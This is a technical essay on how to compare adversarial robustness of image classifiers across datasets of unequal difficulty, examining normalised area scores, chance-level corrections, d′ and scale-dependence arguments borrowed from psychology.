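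*The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) defines difficulty by how a network learns, and calls an image hard if the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels stays large during training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a fixed PGD attack was much lower for hard images than for easy ones. This result nearly follows from the definition, because a small perturbation of L2 size ε can raise the loss by roughly ε times the size of that gradient, and PGD follows the gradient.

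In one experiment, a network trained only on the easiest 60% of the images resisted attacks on easy images better than one trained on a random 60%. The hard images seem to bend the decision boundary closer to the easy ones. An easier dataset can therefore change the network itself as well as make the test easier.

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found something similar in adversarial training. Dropping hard images partway through training raised accuracy on attacked test images, and the gain was larger than in ordinary training. They explain this with a logistic classifier, which converts an image's distance from the boundary into a probability for each class. An image 0.5 units from the boundary on the correct side gets a 38% probability of belonging to the wrong class, and an image 3 units away gets 5%. An attack of size 1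 raises these to 62% and 12%, which makes the hard image much harder to learn and the easy image only slightly harder. According to Lee and colleagues, the network then memorises the hard images, which lowers its robustness on new images.

### Easy and hard classes

Robustness also varies widely between classes of the same dataset. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Under attack, the network classified 71.9% of ships correctly but only 21.2% of cats, although every class has the same number of training images. This 50.7-point gap is larger than the 43.5-point gap between Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although those two networks faced attacks of different sizes.

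Zhi and colleagues attribute the gap to how close together the classes are. In the feature space of a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, cats lie near dogs, birds and deer, and far from cars and trucks. A class with close neighbours on several sides is easier to attack because an attack can push its images across more than one boundary.

The earlier example illustrates this if it has three classes, with means at −4, 0 and +4, standard deviation 1, and boundaries at −2 and +2. Without an attack, the classifier is right on 95.4% of the middle class and 97.7% of each outer class. At ε = 1, those figures fall to 68.3% and 84.1%, so the gap grows from about two points to 16. Dobriban and colleagues describe a more extreme case with three overlapping classes of nearly equal size, where a classifier that never predicts the middle class has higher robust accuracy than the one with the best clean accuracy.

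If the data cause these differences, different models should have the same weak classes. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 17 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of them and dog in the other four, while the strongest was always automobile, horse or truck. Shah and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the data, not the training method. The consistency supports this, but most of these models were trained in similar ways to resist attack, so it doesn't rule out some effect of training.

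Shah and colleagues' score is based on the difference between the model's confidence in the right class and in the most likely wrong class, and it is zero for any image the model gets wrong. Cats could therefore have a low score because the models misclassify more of them, because their images lie closer to the decision boundary, or both. Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models have larger gaps between their highest and lowest class scores, but those models have higher scores overall. The classes are mostly more equal in the high-scoring models by another measure they report, which divides inequality by the average score.

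Classes that are harder to classify without any attack tend to be more vulnerable to one. In *Further Details on Examining Adversarial Evaluation*, Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo estimated the difficulty of each CIFAR-10 class from the results of 156 classifiers. Ships were the easiest and cats the hardest, which matches the two extremes that Zhi and colleagues report under attack. But frogs, the second easiest class, rank only fifth or sixth for robustness in most of the models that Shah and colleagues tested.

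The strength of the attack also affects how large the differences between classes appear. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured the error rate of a ResNet-50 on each ImageNet class. With ordinary training, the class error rates had a standard deviation of 15.7 points on unaltered images but only 4.7 points under PGD at ε = 0.03. The average error under attack was 94%, which left little room for classes to differ, though Amerehi and Healy take the small spread to suggest that the classes are uniformly vulnerable. After adversarial training, the average error under the same attack was 70%, and the standard deviation was 15.8 points.

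## What does an equal chance level hide?

The chance level is 1/K for K equally common classes, whatever the images show. Ten kinds of simple shape, ten species of similar sparrow and ten classes of television static with random labels all have a chance level of 10%. A network might score 100% on the shapes, but its expected accuracy on new images of static would be only 10%. How far accuracy rises above chance depends on the images, the labels and the network.

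Kunhardt and colleagues state that their method assumes equal chance levels, which MNIST and CIFAR-10 have. If chance levels differed, the same accuracy could be impressive on one dataset and no better than guessing on the other. But datasets with equal chance levels can still differ in discriminability. The ResNet50 networks start 89 points above chance on MNIST and 70 points above chance on CIFAR-10. The ten animal groups of CIFAR-100 also have the same chance level as CIFAR-10, yet similar networks did much worse on them.

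### When the chance levels differ

Suppose an attack lowers the accuracy of a two-class model and a ten-class model from 90% to 60% each. Both keep 67% of their raw accuracy, but the two-class model is 10 percentage points above chance, while the ten-class model is 50 points above it.

The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answer for a share s of the images and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then a = s + (1 − s)/K, which gives

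s = (a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

For the two-class model, s falls from 0.80 to 0.20, so it keeps 25%. For the ten-class model, s falls from 0.89 to 0.56, so it keeps 62.5%.

Vision researchers have the same problem. *ASTEROID*, a paper on a tablet test of depth perception, compares results from a four-choice task with earlier results from a two-choice task. Both studies defined a person's threshold as the signal needed to get 75% right. Reaching 75% takes a stronger signal with four choices, so the same person would get a lower (better) threshold on the two-choice task.

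If some classes are more common than others, 1/K is the wrong baseline. Suppose a test set has 900 scans of healthy people and 100 of sick people, and under attack a network is right about 90% of the healthy and 10% of the sick. Its accuracy is 82%, which looks good next to the 1/K baseline of 50%, but always answering "healthy" would score 90%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, is only 50%. In scikit-learn, *balanced_accuracy_score* has an option that rescales it so that random answers score 0 and perfect answers score 1.

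Cohen's kappa, another common measure, subtracts the accuracy expected from random answers that use each label as often as the model did. In the example, the network answers "healthy" 900 times and "sick" 100 times. Random answers in those proportions would be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, which equals the network's accuracy, so kappa is 0.

Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, prove that the expected balanced accuracy and expected kappa of random answers do not depend on how often those answers use each label. Plain accuracy lacks this property. They also show that with more than two classes, correcting a wrong answer does not always raise kappa. Balanced accuracy is therefore the safer choice for an accuracy curve. When the classes are equally common, kappa and rescaled balanced accuracy both reduce to the formula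 for s.

### Accuracy below chance

The formula for s assumes that a model picks at random when it can't classify an input, but an attack pushes it towards wrong answers. In the earlier example of two overlapping classes, accuracy on the hard dataset fell to 1.5%, below the chance level of 50%.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* uses this fact to check attacks. With no limit on perturbation size, an attack should bring accuracy to 0%, if only by turning each image into a real example of another class. If accuracy stays above 0%, the attack is flawed. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020), which proposes a defence, includes this check. Its network's accuracy falls to zero under PGD at large ε, which the paper takes as evidence that the defence does not work merely by hiding useful gradients from the attack.

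A classifier that always answers "cat" has 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every ε, because no perturbation can change its answer. It keeps 100% of its clean accuracy, so it gets a perfect robustness score on any measure based on the share of accuracy kept, including the normalised area R.

A classifier that always answers "cat" can even beat real networks on accuracy under attack. The fully connected networks that Kunhardt and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 kept, on average, 3.4% of their clean accuracy between ε = 0 and 0.3. Even if their clean accuracy had been 100%, their average accuracy would have been about a third of the constant classifier's 10%.

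Some of the CIFAR-10 curves in the same experiments fall and then climb back towards 10% at large ε. Kunhardt and colleagues attribute this to saturation, where many pixel values reach their limits. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.3 can also change it by only 0.1, so true accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. FGSM always moves by the full ε and misses smaller perturbations that would have worked, so the rising part of the curve overstates accuracy.

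The best possible classifier never scores below 1/K, even though trained networks can, because it could always give the same answer. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three images from three classes. Suppose the three are equally common. If the attacker can turn all three into one identical image, the best possible accuracy is 33%, which a constant answer achieves. If the attacker can make any two identical but not all three, a classifier that picks at random between the two possible classes gets 50%. An accuracy below 1/K is therefore a failure of the network that the difficulty of the data can't fully explain.

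Below chance, the corrected score s is negative. At 0% accuracy it equals −1/(K − 1), which is −1 for two classes and −0.11 for ten. If both models in the example fell from 90% to 0% accuracy, the two-class model would keep −125% of its corrected accuracy and the ten-class model −12.5%, although both now get every image wrong. A share of known answers can't be negative, so s can't be interpreted as one below chance. Replacing negative scores with zero avoids this problem, but then a ten-class network with 10% accuracy under attack gets the same score as one with 0%.

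### d′ for K classes

Kunhardt and colleagues suggest that comparing datasets with different chance levels would probably require d′, though they don't calculate it. This measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people detect faint signals. Applied to a classifier, the theory treats the K class scores as independent random numbers, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The score of the right class has mean d′, and the score of every wrong class has mean 0. The classifier is correct when the right class has the highest score, so

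accuracy = ∫ φ(t − d′) Φ(t)^(K−1) dt

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(t) is the share of that distribution below t. The first factor is the density of the right class's score at t. The second is the probability that all K − 1 wrong classes score below t. The integral runs over all values of t. If d′ = 0, the right class's score has the same distribution as the others, so accuracy is 1/K.

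With two classes, the formula simplifies to Φ(d′/√2), and an accuracy of 80% gives d′ = 1.19. With ten classes, the integral has to be evaluated numerically. *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) gives 2.46 for the same accuracy. The required separation is about twice as large because the right class has to outscore nine others instead of one.

The table applies each measure to the two models that fall from 90% to 60%.

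| Measure | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 90% → 60% (keeps 67%) | 90% → 60% (keeps 67%) |
| Chance-corrected accuracy, s | 0.80 → 0.20 (keeps 25%) | 0.89 → 0.56 (keeps 62.5%) |
| d′ | 1.81 → 0.36 (keeps 20%) | 2.98 → 1.77 (keeps 59%) |

The two-class model kept a much smaller share of its d′ than the ten-class model did. But the difference in units lost was much less marked, with the two-class model losing 1.45 and the ten-class model 1.21. Anyone who uses d′ therefore still has to choose between comparing ratios and comparing differences. The example of two overlapping classes is a reason to compare differences, because each unit of ε in that example lowers d′ by the same amount on the easy dataset as on the hard one.

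Converting accuracy to d′ does not make two datasets more comparable when they have the same number of classes. With ten classes, 99% accuracy on MNIST corresponds to a d′ of 4.25 and 80% on CIFAR-10 to 2.46, so the gap between the networks remains, expressed in different units.

The formula also depends on assumptions that do not hold for image data. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, give all the wrong alternatives the same mean, which makes them equally easy to confuse with the right one. But *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) divides the classes of CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles, and a network rarely mistakes a cat for a truck. If dogs are the only class it is likely to confuse with cats, 80% accuracy on cats corresponds to a d′ of about 1.19. If it is likely to confuse trucks with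 any of the three other vehicle classes, 80% accuracy on trucks corresponds to 1.89. The formula for ten classes gives 2.46 in both cases.

Attacks make this problem worse. An attack only has to raise one wrong class above the right one to fool a network, so the right class may still rank second out of ten. But if accuracy falls to 1%, the formula gives a d′ of −1.18, which would mean that the right class usually scores lower than a typical wrong class. At 0% accuracy, d′ is minus infinity, so an accuracy curve that reaches zero has no average d′.

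The formula also assumes that the classifier has no bias towards any answer. Suppose a two-class model is right on 98% of one class and 62% of the other. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the formula gives a d′ of 1.19, but taking the bias into account raises it to 1.67. *Auditory Sketches*, a study of how well people recognise simplified sounds, corrects for listeners' preferences among the answers when estimating a separate d′ for each of four categories. This correction requires a record of which wrong answers were given, which an accuracy curve doesn't include.

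*Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) drops the assumption of normal distributions. For each image, let u be the probability that the right class outscores one randomly chosen wrong class. With K classes, the right class has to outscore K − 1 wrong ones, so the expected accuracy is the average of u^(K−1) over the images.

Accuracy with two classes therefore doesn't determine accuracy with ten. If u is 0.9 for every image, accuracy is 90% with two classes and 39% with ten. If u is 1 for half the images and 0.8 for the rest, accuracy is still 90% with two classes but 57% with ten. The d′ formula predicts 61% with ten classes.

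Even this more general rule requires that the classes are drawn at random from a large pool and that each class's score does not depend on which other classes are present. Zheng and colleagues note that multilayer neural networks don't meet the second condition. All the classes share the network's internal features, so training with an extra class can change the scores of the others.

### More classes, more boundaries

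Adding classes lowers the chance level and also gives an attack more ways to succeed, because it can push an image into any of the wrong classes. Suppose we grade a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 only on whether it can tell animals from vehicles. Mistaking a cat for a dog no longer counts as an error, though mistaking it for a truck still does. The network's accuracy on this easier question is at least as high at every ε, even though the network and the images are the same.

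Dai and colleagues prove a similar result for the best possible classifier. When it is told that the right answer is one of m classes, its lowest possible error under attack never falls as m grows. They also trained a network to resist attack on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, bird and ship), but its error did not get much below 60% at an attack size where the best possible error is close to zero. Earlier work with two classes had found a much smaller gap between trained networks and the best possible error, and Dai and colleagues suggest that current training methods struggle more when there are more classes. But a classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 67% with three classes and 50% with two, so the difference in chance levels may explain part of the larger gap.

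Experiments that only add classes can't separate these effects. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) trained networks on growing subsets of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, starting with the first few labels and adding the rest in order. Robustness generally fell as classes were added, with some noise. But the amount of training data also grew, and on CIFAR-10 the first two classes are airplanes and cars, while cats, usually the weakest class under attack, come fourth.

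*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) kept the total number of training images at 10,000 and aimed for similar clean accuracy in all its classifiers. Accuracy under FGSM still fell as classes were added. But the chance level also fell, so equal clean accuracy did not mean equal performance relative to guessing.

In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) varied the number of training labels but kept the test question the same. They picked one CIFAR-10 class, such as dog, and used adversarial training to train nine ResNet-18 networks on the same images with two to ten labels. The first network learned only "dog" and "other", the next "dog", one more class and "other", and so on up to all ten classes. An attack counted as successful only if it turned a dog into something else or something else into a dog. Confusions among the other classes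 therefore didn't affect the score, and the chance level was the same for every network. They repeated the experiment with 20 random orderings of the classes.

Robust accuracy still fell as the number of training labels rose. Cutting the labels from ten to six made little difference, but cutting them to four or two made the networks much more robust. In a separate run without adversarial training, clean accuracy on the same question rose slightly with more labels. So the labels used in training can affect robustness even when they barely affect clean accuracy, and a correction based on the chance level would not account for this. However, nine-tenths of CIFAR-10 test images belong to the "other" group, so a two-label network that tends to predict "other" could look robust on this question for that reason alone.

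The same researchers then combined ten such two-label networks into one ten-class classifier, which predicts the class whose network is most confident. This raised accuracy under PGD with an L2 limit of 0.5 from 61.5% to 63.5% for ResNet-18, and from 47.4% to 55.4% for a smaller network. Clean accuracy fell by about two points for ResNet-18 and rose by more than one point for the smaller network. Simpler training labels therefore bring only a small benefit for the stronger architecture once the combined model chooses among all ten classes.

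*Feature Averaging* (2024) found that training labels had the opposite effect. It compared ResNet-18 networks trained with two labels to networks trained with ten, and tested both on the same two-class task, which was odd versus even digits for MNIST and two groups of five classes for CIFAR-10. The networks trained with ten labels had higher accuracy under L∞ attacks on both datasets. The survey by Xiong and colleagues also cites work in which coarse labels make networks more vulnerable by leading to poorer internal features.

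The training method may explain the disagreement. Qian and colleagues trained their networks on attacked images, whereas *Feature Averaging* is about what networks learn from ordinary gradient descent. The two papers also differ in how they turned ten class scores into a two-way answer. Qian and colleagues checked whether the top-scoring class was the chosen one, while *Feature Averaging* added up the scores within each group of five and compared the totals. No experiment here varies the training method while keeping the test question and scoring rule fixed, so it is unclear whether finer labels generally help or hurt robustness.

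## Does correcting for clean accuracy solve the problem?

MNIST and CIFAR-10 have the same chance level, so Kunhardt and colleagues correct only for clean accuracy. Their score, the normalised area R, is the average accuracy over an interval of perturbation sizes from ε₀ to ε₁, divided by the accuracy at ε₀:

R = [ 1 / ( f(ε₀)(ε₁ − ε₀) ) ] · ∫ f(ε) dε

The integral runs from ε₀ to ε₁. In the experiments, ε₀ is 0, so f(ε₀) is the clean accuracy. R is 1 if the attack never lowers accuracy, and close to 0 if even the smallest attack makes the network fail on nearly every image.

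R is also a measure of relative change. At any ε, the relative change in accuracy is

C(ε) = ( f(ε) − f(ε₀) ) / f(ε₀) = f(ε)/f(ε₀) − 1

The average of f(ε)/f(ε₀) over the interval is R, so the average of the relative change C is R − 1. For example, a network with R = 0.4 loses 60% of its clean accuracy on average over the interval.

In practice, researchers measure f at a few perturbation sizes and join the points with straight lines (the trapezoid rule). Suppose accuracy is 80% at ε = 0, 40% at 0.1, 20% at 0.2 and 10% at 0.3. The averages over the three steps are 60%, 30% and 15%. The steps are equally wide, so the overall average is 35%, and R = 35/80 = 0.4375. The relative changes at the four points are 0, −50%, −75% and −87.5%. Their average under the same rule is −56.25%, and 1 − 0.5625 is again 0.4375.

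If the interval stopped at 0.1, the same network would score 0.75, so two values of R are comparable only if they are computed over the same interval. Kunhardt and colleagues use 0 to 0.3 for both datasets, but the same ε can damage some images much more than others. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, people can often still read an MNIST digit at ε = 0.3, while noise of size 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. The last third of the interval therefore mostly tests whether a network can classify CIFAR-10 images that people can't recognise.

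### MNIST against CIFAR-10

The main experiment used three architectures: LeNet, a small early convolutional network; ResNet50, which is much deeper; and a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 7,500 units. Kunhardt and colleagues computed R under FGSM for the 20 matched pairs of networks of each type, 120 networks in all. These are the averages at the end of training:

| Architecture | R on MNIST | R on CIFAR-10 | Ratio |
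|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.097 | 5.4 |
| ResNet50 | 0.572 | 0.139 | 4.1 |
| Fully connected | 0.313 | 0.034 | 9.2 |

All three gaps are significant at the 5% level under Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally. Even the smallest gap, 0.28, is about seven times the largest standard deviation within a group, 0.04. But the 20 networks in a group differ mainly in their random initial weights, so the test shows only that another 20 networks would give much the same result. The experiment has just one dataset of digits and one of objects, so it can't show that digits are generally more robust than objects.

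Dividing by clean accuracy made only a modest difference. Without it, the ResNet50 networks would have average accuracies of about 57% on MNIST and 11% on CIFAR-10, a ratio of 5.1 instead of 4.1. The clean accuracies, 99% and 80%, differ by a factor of only 1.24, so most of the gap comes from accuracy falling more steeply on CIFAR-10.

However, the CIFAR-10 scores are too low to carry much information. The trapezoid rule draws a line from clean accuracy down to the first attacked point, at ε = 0.0125, so a network that got every attacked image wrong would still score 0.021. The fully connected networks scored 0.034. A ResNet50 that fell from 80% accuracy to the 10% chance level at the smallest attack and stayed there would score 0.143, slightly more than the real ResNet50s did.

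### A one-step attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against using FGSM as the only attack in an evaluation, because its inventors never meant it to be a strong one. Kunhardt and colleagues cite this advice but give reasons for using only FGSM. It was enough to fool the networks in preliminary tests, and because it takes less computation than PGD, they could train and attack more networks. They were also not proposing a defence.

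The last reason has some merit, because weak attacks are most misleading when someone has designed or trained a network to withstand them. But comparing datasets also requires the attack to be about equally weak on both, and there is reason to doubt that FGSM is.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe how confidence can hide a network's weaknesses. Let p_y be the probability that the network gives to the right class, and let z be its class scores before it converts them to probabilities. The gradient of the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is

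∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. As p_y approaches 1, every p_i approaches 0 and so does the whole gradient. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, so a tiny gradient serves it as well as a large one. But once the computer rounds an entry to exactly zero, there is no sign to follow, and FGSM leaves that pixel alone.

Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network for which almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero, and PGD barely affected it. When they divided all its class scores by a constant, which does not change its predictions, PGD became much more effective.

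MNIST networks with 99% accuracy are probably more confident on test images than CIFAR-10 networks with 80%. If that confidence makes some of their gradients vanish, FGSM will overstate robustness more on MNIST. I am inferring this, since Kunhardt and colleagues don't report how confident their networks were. The overstatement could help explain why R grew late in training. ResNet50's score on MNIST rose from 0.405 after 50 epochs (passes through the training images) to 0.572 after 125. The networks may also have become harder to fool.

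Kunhardt and colleagues ask whether a stronger attack would widen the difference between the datasets, but it might instead leave little to compare. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that an ordinarily trained network classified none of 10,000 test images correctly under PGD at ε = 0.1 or 0.2. If PGD also reduced the accuracy of both sets of networks to zero from ε = 0.1 upwards, two-thirds of the interval would contribute nothing to R, and R could not exceed one third for either set.

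### What the division leaves in

R fully removes the effect of difficulty only when the harder dataset's accuracy curve is a scaled-down copy of the easier one's. For example, suppose a fifth of the test images are blank, and a network fails on them at every ε. Its accuracy curve is then 0.8 times what it would have been without them, and dividing by clean accuracy cancels the 0.8.

Real difficulty usually changes the shape of the curve too. In the earlier example of two overlapping classes, R over the interval from 0 to 2 is 0.88 on the easy dataset and 0.56 on the hard one. Dividing by clean accuracy removes the easy dataset's initial 19-point lead, but not the difference in distance from the decision boundary.

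R also gives a perfect score to a classifier that ignores its input, and networks that have barely begun to learn can score surprisingly high. The table compares scores after one epoch with scores at the end of training.

| Architecture | MNIST, first epoch | MNIST, final | CIFAR-10, first epoch | CIFAR-10, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.438 | 0.521 | 0.156 | 0.097 |
| ResNet50 | 0.243 | 0.572 | 0.222 | 0.139 |
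| Fully connected | 0.272 | 0.313 | 0.087 | 0.034 |

On CIFAR-10, all three architectures scored higher after one epoch of training than after the full 125 or 300. After one epoch, the ResNet50 networks' scores did not differ significantly between the two datasets.

The early networks likely scored higher because their clean accuracy was closer to chance, though this is only an inference from the formula. A network that falls from 40% to 10% keeps a quarter of its accuracy, while one that falls from 80% to 10% keeps an eighth, even though both end up at chance. The LeNet and ResNet50 scores fell by a factor of 1.6 over training, as they would if clean accuracy rose from 50% to 80% and accuracy under attack stayed the same.

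This probably doesn't explain all of the drop for the fully connected networks. Their score fell by a factor of 2.5, and clean accuracy would have had to grow by the same factor to account for that. Perhaps networks with little training are also less sensitive to small pixel changes, in which case part of their higher score reflects real robustness.

A defence can raise R in the same way, by lowering the clean accuracy that R divides by. *VanillaBench* (2026) measures how much clean accuracy robust models lose. Its robust ImageNet models have clean accuracies between 50% and 84%, compared with 93.58% for the ordinary reference model. Suppose an attack reduces an ordinary model's accuracy from 90% to 45%, and a defended model's from 60% to 36%. The defended model keeps 60% of its accuracy and the ordinary one keeps 50%, but the defended model makes more mistakes both with and without the attack.

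### The choice of scale

Kunhardt and colleagues prefer ratios to differences because, they argue, a difference doesn't properly account for a model's clean accuracy. But a ratio is only one way to account for it, and another way can reverse the ranking. Suppose an attack lowers model A from 99% to 89% and model B from 80% to 71%. The log-odds of an accuracy a is ln( a / (1 − a) ), the logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong one.

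| Measure | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 89.9% | 88.8% | A |
| Percentage points lost | 10 | 9 | B |
| Loss in log-odds | 2.50 | 0.49 | B |
| Growth in the error rate | 11-fold | 1.45-fold | B |

The right measure depends on how an attack works, which can't be determined from these four accuracies alone. Ratios are the natural choice if an attack makes a model misclassify a fixed share of the images it would otherwise get right, regardless of their difficulty. If the attack instead moves every image a fixed distance towards the boundary, as in the example with two overlapping classes, the natural choice is to convert the accuracies back into distances. Measured this way, A loses 1.10 standard deviations and B only 0.29.

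Even the ranking of MNIST against CIFAR-10 depends on the choice of scale. Under attack, ResNet50's average accuracy falls by about 42 points from its clean level on MNIST and 69 points on CIFAR-10, so differences favour MNIST, as ratios do. In log-odds, though, the drop is about 4.3 on MNIST and 3.5 on CIFAR-10, which favours CIFAR-10. This isn't good evidence that the CIFAR-10 networks are harder to fool, because they are already down to about chance and a stronger attack could push them much lower.

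### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists encountered both parts of this problem decades ago. People with schizophrenia tend to do worse than others on almost every task, so researchers looked for the tasks on which they did especially badly, hoping to find a specific deficit. Chapman and Chapman argued in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1973 that artefacts made most such studies hard to interpret.

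Chapman and Chapman explain in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984) that a general weakness produces the largest gap on tests with the greatest reliability and variance, which are usually those with items of middling difficulty. If scores follow a normal curve, a weakness of one standard deviation lowers a score of 99% to 91%, but a score of 69% to 31%. Someone comparing the two tests might conclude that the illness causing the weakness mainly affects whatever the second test measures. The same reasoning applies when an attack lowers networks' accuracy on MNIST, where clean accuracy is near 100%, and on CIFAR-10, where it is lower.

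The Chapmans proposed matching the tasks before comparing the groups, by choosing tests with equal reliability and equally difficult items, on which healthy people's scores have similar averages and spreads. *Demonstrating specific cognitive deficits* (Strauss, 2001) repeats the warning that these comparisons are ambiguous unless the tests have comparable discriminating power, the ability to detect true differences between people. Researchers disagree about how to measure that power. The Chapmans suggested using the variance of people's true scores, and *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* tests that suggestion in simulations.

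The equivalent for networks would be to find digits and photographs that ordinarily trained networks classify with the same clean accuracy. Matching clean accuracy would not be enough, because images in two datasets with equal clean accuracy can lie at very different distances from the decision boundary.

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) shows that a difference in rates of decline can depend on the scale of measurement. In its example, people in two conditions try to recall something after 5 seconds or after 20, and the probability of recall drops further in the second condition. Recall probability is only a stand-in for the quality of the information in memory, and nobody knows the exact function that links them, so the larger drop doesn't establish that forgetting is faster in that condition. Loftus draws four possible increasing functions. With two of them, quality also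 declines faster in the second condition. With the third it declines equally in both, and with the fourth it declines faster in the first.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so equal increases in speed produce unequal savings in time. They also surveyed psychologists, textbooks and published papers, and found that the field was still largely unaware of the problem 33 years after Loftus.

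Loftus gives a rule for when a difference remains under every change of scale. If the two lines on the graph cross, no rescaling that keeps the order of the scores can make them parallel. Some rescaling can if the lines never cross or touch, whichever variable is on the horizontal axis. ResNet50's accuracy under attack falls from 99% to an average of 57% on MNIST and from 80% to 11% on CIFAR-10. These lines don't cross or touch with either variable on the horizontal axis, so on some scale both losses are equal. Measuring more attack sizes doesn't rule out such a scale, because one scale can equalise the losses at all of them as long as both curves keep falling and never meet.

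A third dataset could help. With three datasets and three attack sizes, Loftus describes a further test called double cancellation. One of his numerical examples, recast as accuracies under attack, looks like this:

| | No attack | Small attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Dataset 2 | 65% | 50% | 45% |
| Dataset 3 | 55% | 35% | 10% |

These datasets differ in how much an attack lowers their scores, whatever scale accuracy is measured on. Suppose instead that on some scale each attack lowered every dataset's score by the same amount. Accuracy is higher on dataset 1 under the small attack (70%) than on dataset 2 without an attack (65%), so the gap between their unattacked scores must exceed the drop from the small attack. Accuracy is also higher on dataset 2 under the large attack (45%) than on dataset 3 under the small one (35%), so the gap between their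 unattacked scores must exceed the extra drop from the large attack. Adding the two gaps shows that accuracy should be higher on dataset 1 under the large attack than on dataset 3 without an attack. It is actually lower (50% against 55%), so no such scale exists.

Researchers who study forgetting have also argued over ratios. Rivera-Lares and Della Sala count forgotten items rather than the proportion forgotten, because a proportion introduces "an arbitrary dependence" on how much people knew at the start. R has the same weakness. *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* (2025) describes a model much like the example of two overlapping classes. If memories have normally distributed strengths and all weaken at a steady rate, the share above the recall threshold does not fall at a steady rate. An attack reduces an image's distance from the boundary much as time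 reduces a memory's strength.

Wixted contrasts vertical and horizontal ways of comparing forgetting curves. A vertical comparison measures how much people forget in a given time, and a horizontal one measures how long they take to fall from one given level to another. The great advantage of the horizontal comparison is that rescaling accuracy doesn't affect it. For classifiers, it would mean finding the increase in ε that takes accuracy from, say, 80% to 60%. In the example of two overlapping classes, this increase is 0.59 on both datasets, so the gap disappears. But the comparison ignores the drop from 99% to 80% on the easy dataset, which has no counterpart on the hard one. An attacker still has to cause that drop, so it would be a mistake to leave it out when judging how safe a system is.

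### Other corrections

Some robustness researchers start every curve at 100% by scoring a model against its own predictions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that some papers count an attack as successful whenever it changes the model's answer, even if the original answer was wrong. This score leaves out clean accuracy. But images that a model gets wrong often lie near the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes easily. In the example of two overlapping classes, an attack of size 1 leaves 91% of answers unchanged on the easy dataset and 47% on the hard one. This gap is slightly wider than the gap between the shares of clean accuracy kept on the two datasets. A classifier that ignores its input again gets a perfect score.

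Others score only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* does this when it studies the path an attack takes, so that existing errors don't affect the results. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also attacks only correctly classified images, but reports the images still classified correctly afterward as a share of the whole test set, which is ordinary robust accuracy.

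Dividing the number of images still classified correctly at perturbation size ε by the number classified correctly without perturbation gives f(ε)/f(0), the quantity that R averages. Restricting the test to images that were originally classified correctly therefore makes the same correction as R, provided that originally misclassified images count as failures at every ε. It also filters the two networks' datasets unequally, keeping nearly all the images for a network with 99% clean accuracy but dropping the hardest fifth for one with 80%.

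Three other scores use the area under the curve without dividing by clean accuracy. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) averages accuracy from 0 to a maximum ε. This makes sense for comparing defences on one dataset, where users care about total accuracy, but in comparisons across datasets, an easier dataset keeps the full advantage of its higher clean accuracy.

*Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) measures the area between the model's curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier that always gives the same answer. A classifier that ignores its input now scores 0, as it should. If the curve falls in a straight line from clean accuracy A to the naive accuracy N at perturbation size S, the area is a triangle:

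area = ½ · S · (A − N)

The paper compares a model by Mądry and colleagues, with A = 90.9% and S ≈ 0.03, to its own model, with A = 68.4% and S ≈ 0.07. The less accurate model has the larger area, 0.0197 compared with 0.0124, because it withstands larger attacks. But the area still grows with clean accuracy. If two ten-class models both reach chance at the same S, the area is 27% larger for a model with 99% clean accuracy than for one with 80%.

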